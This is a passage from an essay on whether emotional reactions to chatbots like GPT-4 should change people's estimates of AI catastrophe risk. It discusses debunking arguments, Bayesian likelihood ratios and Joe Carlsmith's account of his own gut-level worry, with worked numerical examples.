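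Vavova interprets White as thinking that such discoveries trouble us only because they reveal that other intelligent people disagree. She replies that a bias could affect everyone in the same way, in which case nobody would disagree but everyone would still have reason to worry. Something like this could have happened in 2023, when millions of people encountered very similar chatbots within a few months. If the same illusion affected many researchers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit making a related point about attitudes that evolution has given everyone. If we would all have an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it doesn't support it.

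In Vavova's main example, an imaginary experiment, a woman watches a short video and then reads data about pet therapy for chronically ill old people. The data convince her, and she buys her grandmother a puppy. When she gets home, she finds an email from the experimenters explaining that they hid images in the video for half the participants, to make them read the data in a particular way. The images worked on everyone in that half, but the experimenters can't tell her whether she was in it.

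The woman can't reasonably answer that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the lucky half. That argument relies on the belief in question. Someone could conceivably have manipulated the experimenters too, but they have no evidence of it, while the woman has learned that there is a 50% chance it happened to her. Vavova therefore distinguishes possible error from probable error. She argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken.

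She rejects a stricter principle that people must lower their confidence unless they can show independently that they are reliable. This principle would require everyone to prove that they aren't brains in vats, which nobody can do. White is suspicious of debunking arguments because he thinks they depend on it.

By Vavova's standard, a researcher who became alarmed after using GPT-4 needs to revise her risk estimate only if she has evidence that the vividness of the experience probably affected her, not just that it might have. The experiments on vivid messages and on long explanations provide some evidence of this, and that evidence doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. But the measured effects of vividness are small, so they justify only a small correction, and they don't show whether she should raise or lower her estimate. If her conversations were pleasant, they may have made her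 too hopeful. Vavova acknowledges that people generally can't correct for an influence unless they know how it affected them.

In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning what caused a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. Learning the cause may still be a good reason to investigate further. A researcher who suspects that one strange conversation frightened her could reread the transcript, test the model on new problems, and ask a sceptical colleague to criticise her reasoning.

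Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, points out that we often reject what others tell us by attributing biases to them, and asks how often this can justify keeping our own view when they disagree. Someone who dismisses Hinton's warning as an ELIZA effect needs evidence that Hinton probably went wrong. The claim that AI is obviously safe doesn't count as evidence, because that is the point in dispute. The critic should also check whether the evidence against Hinton's view counts against their own.

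### The test in numbers

The second premise of the debunking argument says that the conversation would have caused alarm whether the risk was high or low. Bayes' rule makes this more exact. What matters is how much more likely the reaction is in a dangerous world, where AI will cause a catastrophe, than in a safe one:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{safe})}$$

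A user might think catastrophe has a 5% chance before she tries a chatbot. Of 1,000 equally likely worlds, 50 would then be dangerous and 950 safe. If the chatbot would alarm her in 40% of the worlds of each kind, it would do so in 20 dangerous worlds and 380 safe ones. Her estimate after the alarm should be 20 out of 400, which is still 5%. If it would alarm her in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 40% of the safe ones, it would do so in 40 dangerous worlds and 380 safe ones, and her estimate should rise to 40 out of 420, or about 9.5%.

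| Likelihood ratio | Credence after the reaction, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 19 | 50% |

A completely successful debunking argument would show that the user's reaction was equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. The user would then return to the original estimate of 5%, not to zero. Someone who moves from 5% to 50% because of the reaction alone is treating it as 19 times likelier if AI is dangerous, and few people would defend that figure for a feeling.

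Nobody can measure the ratio, because we can observe only one world. But a ratio of 1 is fairly plausible for Roose's distress at a declaration of love, since a program trained on human fiction could produce such a declaration however the future turns out. It is less plausible for Bengio's surprise at GPT-4's progress in reasoning, because fast progress seems more likely in worlds where powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it.

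A reaction with a high likelihood ratio can still mislead someone who counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the user doubles her odds because of GPT-4's exam results, raising her credence from 5% to 9.5%, and then doubles them again because those results alarmed her. She ends at about 17% on a single piece of evidence. Her alarm should count separately only if it responds to something she hasn't already included, such as a pattern in the model's behaviour that she has noticed but can't yet describe.

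### Testing the earlier calm

The same test applies to people's earlier calm. Bengio, who had read Russell's argument years earlier, took comfort from the weakness of the programs in his laboratory. But programs would have been weak in 2015 whether or not AI would later become dangerous, so their weakness had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and did little to justify a low estimate.

A researcher in 2015 might have thought the written arguments justified a credence of 10% but settled on 5% because the danger felt unreal. She was treating this feeling as about half as likely if AI was dangerous as if it was safe. If nearly everyone would have felt that way in either case, she should have stayed at 10%. A chatbot that made the danger feel real to her in 2023 would then have corrected her mistake, and she could reasonably double her credence without any new evidence about AI.

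Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute may have beliefs open to debunking explanations. These explanations needn't be equally strong. In one of Vavova's variations on Cohen's story, Cohen has independent reason to think that Harvard students were more likely than Oxford students to be swayed by a charismatic teacher, so he needn't give up his belief. Bengio can say something similar, because his wish to think well of his own work favoured his earlier lack of worry about AI risk.

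If the explanations for alarm and calm are equally strong, neither feeling is much evidence about the risk, and we have to rely on the arguments and the record of what AI systems do. Pollock thinks that people with equally good reasons for and against a conclusion should withhold belief, but he separates this from the question of what to do. A doctor who can't decide between two diseases may be right to treat neither if both are mild and the wrong treatment would be harmful. Her decision depends on how much harm each choice could do. Similarly, distrusting one's alarm about AI isn't in itself a reason to oppose precautions.

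### Carlsmith's account of his own reaction

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined his own growing worry about AI. When he first heard of the risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, took its argument seriously and eventually worked on the subject, but the risk never felt real to him. He could picture nuclear war as charred cities, but for AI he pictured nanobots (microscopic robots), which he "wasn't good at imagining". When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, how to picture AI killing everyone, the person suggested "whirling knives".

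At the time, Carlsmith thought that his gut feeling might be more accurate than his explicit reasoning, and that his lack of alarm was a reason to doubt the argument. He trusted that feeling less after using one of the newest language models. He already knew about the scaling laws, expected models to improve quickly and had no theory that implied progress would stop, so the model was roughly what his explicit views had predicted. Yet at a gut level he still reacted as if to a "fire alarm".

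A less frightening case made the mistake clearer to him. In April 2023 he opened a paper about 25 AI characters in a simulated town who spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a computer simulation, though the paper contained almost nothing he didn't already expect. Months earlier a friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he hadn't doubted it.

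Carlsmith compares this to soldiers who know before they leave home that friends will die, but learn what that means only in the trenches. He also quotes Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, as saying that AI risk is abstract only in the way that the Second World War was abstract in 1935. People had only a vague idea of the war then, but it turned out to be quite concrete.

He then works through an example about GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall credence should be

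$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

But GPT-6 is still far away, and its distance may weaken her sense of the danger. From there she might put the chance of catastrophe at only 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart, which gives

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

When a scary GPT-6 does arrive, she has a gut reaction of fear and raises her estimate to 50%, though she had predicted it would be 20%. Carlsmith shows that she could lose money this way. She agrees in advance that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will sell for \$30 a ticket that pays \$100 in a catastrophe. (He ignores the problem of collecting the winnings.) She expects to value the ticket at \$20 by then, but when the time comes she values it at \$50 and still has to sell it for \$30.

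The example shows that she can't consistently plan on 20% if she expects to say 50% in the same situation and would trust that judgment. She could raise the distant estimate, or decide now that her judgment will be unreliable when she is frightened. The example doesn't prove that 42% is right and 18% wrong.

Carlsmith found a similar inconsistency in his own work. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance of sufficiently advanced, agentic AI by then. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is developed, so he was in effect predicting that he would feel 92% confident of survival when he faced it. He realised that he would be much more scared than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

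### When a predictable change is rational

Carlsmith shows that rational people can predict which way their beliefs will probably move without having reason to change them now. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will tell her, should expect to become more confident. Her credence has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero. Bayes' rule requires her present credence to equal the average of these possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is, and that average is 99%. In the GPT-6 example, too, the credence has an 80% chance of rising from 42% to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%.

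A person can even expect to become more worried about something she thinks is unlikely. In an example Carlsmith took from Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. They therefore start with an 8% credence that they will die. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign at the one-mile point, and their credence will then rise to 10%. Someone who thought in 2021 that powerful AI was likely, but probably not disastrous, could reasonably have expected to grow more worried as it approached.

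The size of a predictable rise has a limit, however. Let $c$ be someone's credence now, and $q$ the chance that it will at least double. Credences can't fall below zero, so the average of her future credences is at least $q \times 2c$. That average must equal $c$, so

$$q \times 2c \le c \quad \text{and therefore} \quad q \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Nobody should therefore think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will increase tenfold. The imagined researcher whose credence in catastrophe rose from 2% to 5% when a chatbot passed the bar exam obeys this rule. She should have thought an increase of two and a half times at most 40% likely, and on her figures there was a 24% chance that such a chatbot would appear.

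Under this rule, people with extreme views should think they are very unlikely ever to move far from them. Carlsmith applies it to the sceptic David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that credence should think there is at most one chance in 50,000 that it will ever reach 1%. If they also expect AI to become very impressive, its impressiveness alone shouldn't raise their credence to 1%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

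Someone can be surprised without breaking this limit. A researcher who jumped from 5% to 50% in 2023 may have seen something she had good reason to think unlikely. Or her earlier figure may have been careless, in which case Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better one. He warns against treating people as if they had a complete set of future credences. His own worry varies from day to day, perhaps because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, as Grace suggested to him.

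### The view from close up

The limit on predictable change applies only to people who trust their future judgment. Carlsmith mostly does, because his future self will have more information. He also thinks some things have to be realised as well as believed. In his example, a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means.

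This comparison supports less than Carlsmith needs. The soldier understands better how terrible each death is, which is a reason to try harder to prevent deaths. But he has no better idea of how many people will die, and that number corresponds to the probability in a risk estimate. Similarly, someone who suddenly grasps what human extinction would mean may rightly decide that she had cared too little about a 5% risk, but she hasn't learned that the risk is 10%.

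Carlsmith himself gives the best counterexample. People who are afraid of flying know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. The fear is as likely on a safe flight as on one that crashes, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence of a crash. They can also check their fear against the safety record of millions of flights. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so a person frightened by a new model can't check in the same way whether her fear is a phobia.

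But she can ask what she has learned from being close. A researcher who tests a model learns what it can do, where it fails and whether it follows instructions, whereas a nervous passenger learns nothing about the engines by sitting in her seat. This justifies much of Carlsmith's trust in the close-up view, but not trust in whatever fear remains once she has taken those findings into account. He calls the choice between the two viewpoints a "judgment call".

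Carlsmith applies his policy in both directions. If his future self meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than expected, he will take that as evidence that his present self is missing something. But familiar surroundings can also make a person too calm. Carlsmith suspects that when a machine passes a coding interview, someone sitting in their usual flat may decide that this can't be what they used to fear.

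Starting to feel what one already believes can also make people reason worse. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to the essay, describes how this kind of change affected its author's thinking about AI. He thought his opinions on AI safety became somewhat better, but he also became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work and thought less clearly. On balance, he believed the change had made him worse at forming true beliefs. This is one person's account, and he had other difficulties at the time and thought he was unusually vulnerable. Carlsmith replied that whether to believe one's gut is a separate question from how to handle it in practice. The two were hard to separate in this case, because the distress affected the writer's reasoning.

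### New facts, neglected facts and feelings

Whether a debunking argument succeeds against a person's belief depends on what the conversation changed. It may have taught her a new fact, as when Hinton learned that PaLM could explain a joke he had expected to be too hard for it. She can tell that fact to a colleague who has never used the program, and if he has the same background, he should revise his risk estimate by about as much as she did. The debunking argument fails in this case because the conversation caused her belief by giving her evidence for it.

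A conversation with GPT-4 may instead make someone take seriously something she already knew. This largely describes Carlsmith's reaction to language models, and part of Bengio's. An accurate report of the conversation would have told her nothing new. Bayes' rule in its usual form can't represent such a change, because it applies to people who have already drawn every conclusion from what they know, and real people haven't. A vivid experience that makes her finish the reasoning can improve her estimate, even if the experience itself isn't evidence of danger. She can check whether it did by writing down the facts she already knew and working out what credence they support, leaving out how she felt.

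If she can't point to a new fact or one she had neglected, she may have only a feeling, and the debunking argument succeeds. Her credence should then return to what it would have been without the feeling. Some of what kept Roose awake was probably a feeling of this kind.

Most changes of mind will have a mixture of causes, some of which justify the change and some of which may not. Suppose a researcher's estimate of AI risk rises from 5% to 30% after a month with GPT-4. What she learned about its abilities, all of which she could have read in a good report, justifies a rise to 10%. An argument about control that she accepted years ago but never used in her estimate justifies a further rise to 18%. She can explain the remaining 12 percentage points only by a conversation that she keeps thinking about. She should reread it in case it contains something she noticed without realising. If she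 finds nothing, she should settle at about 18%.
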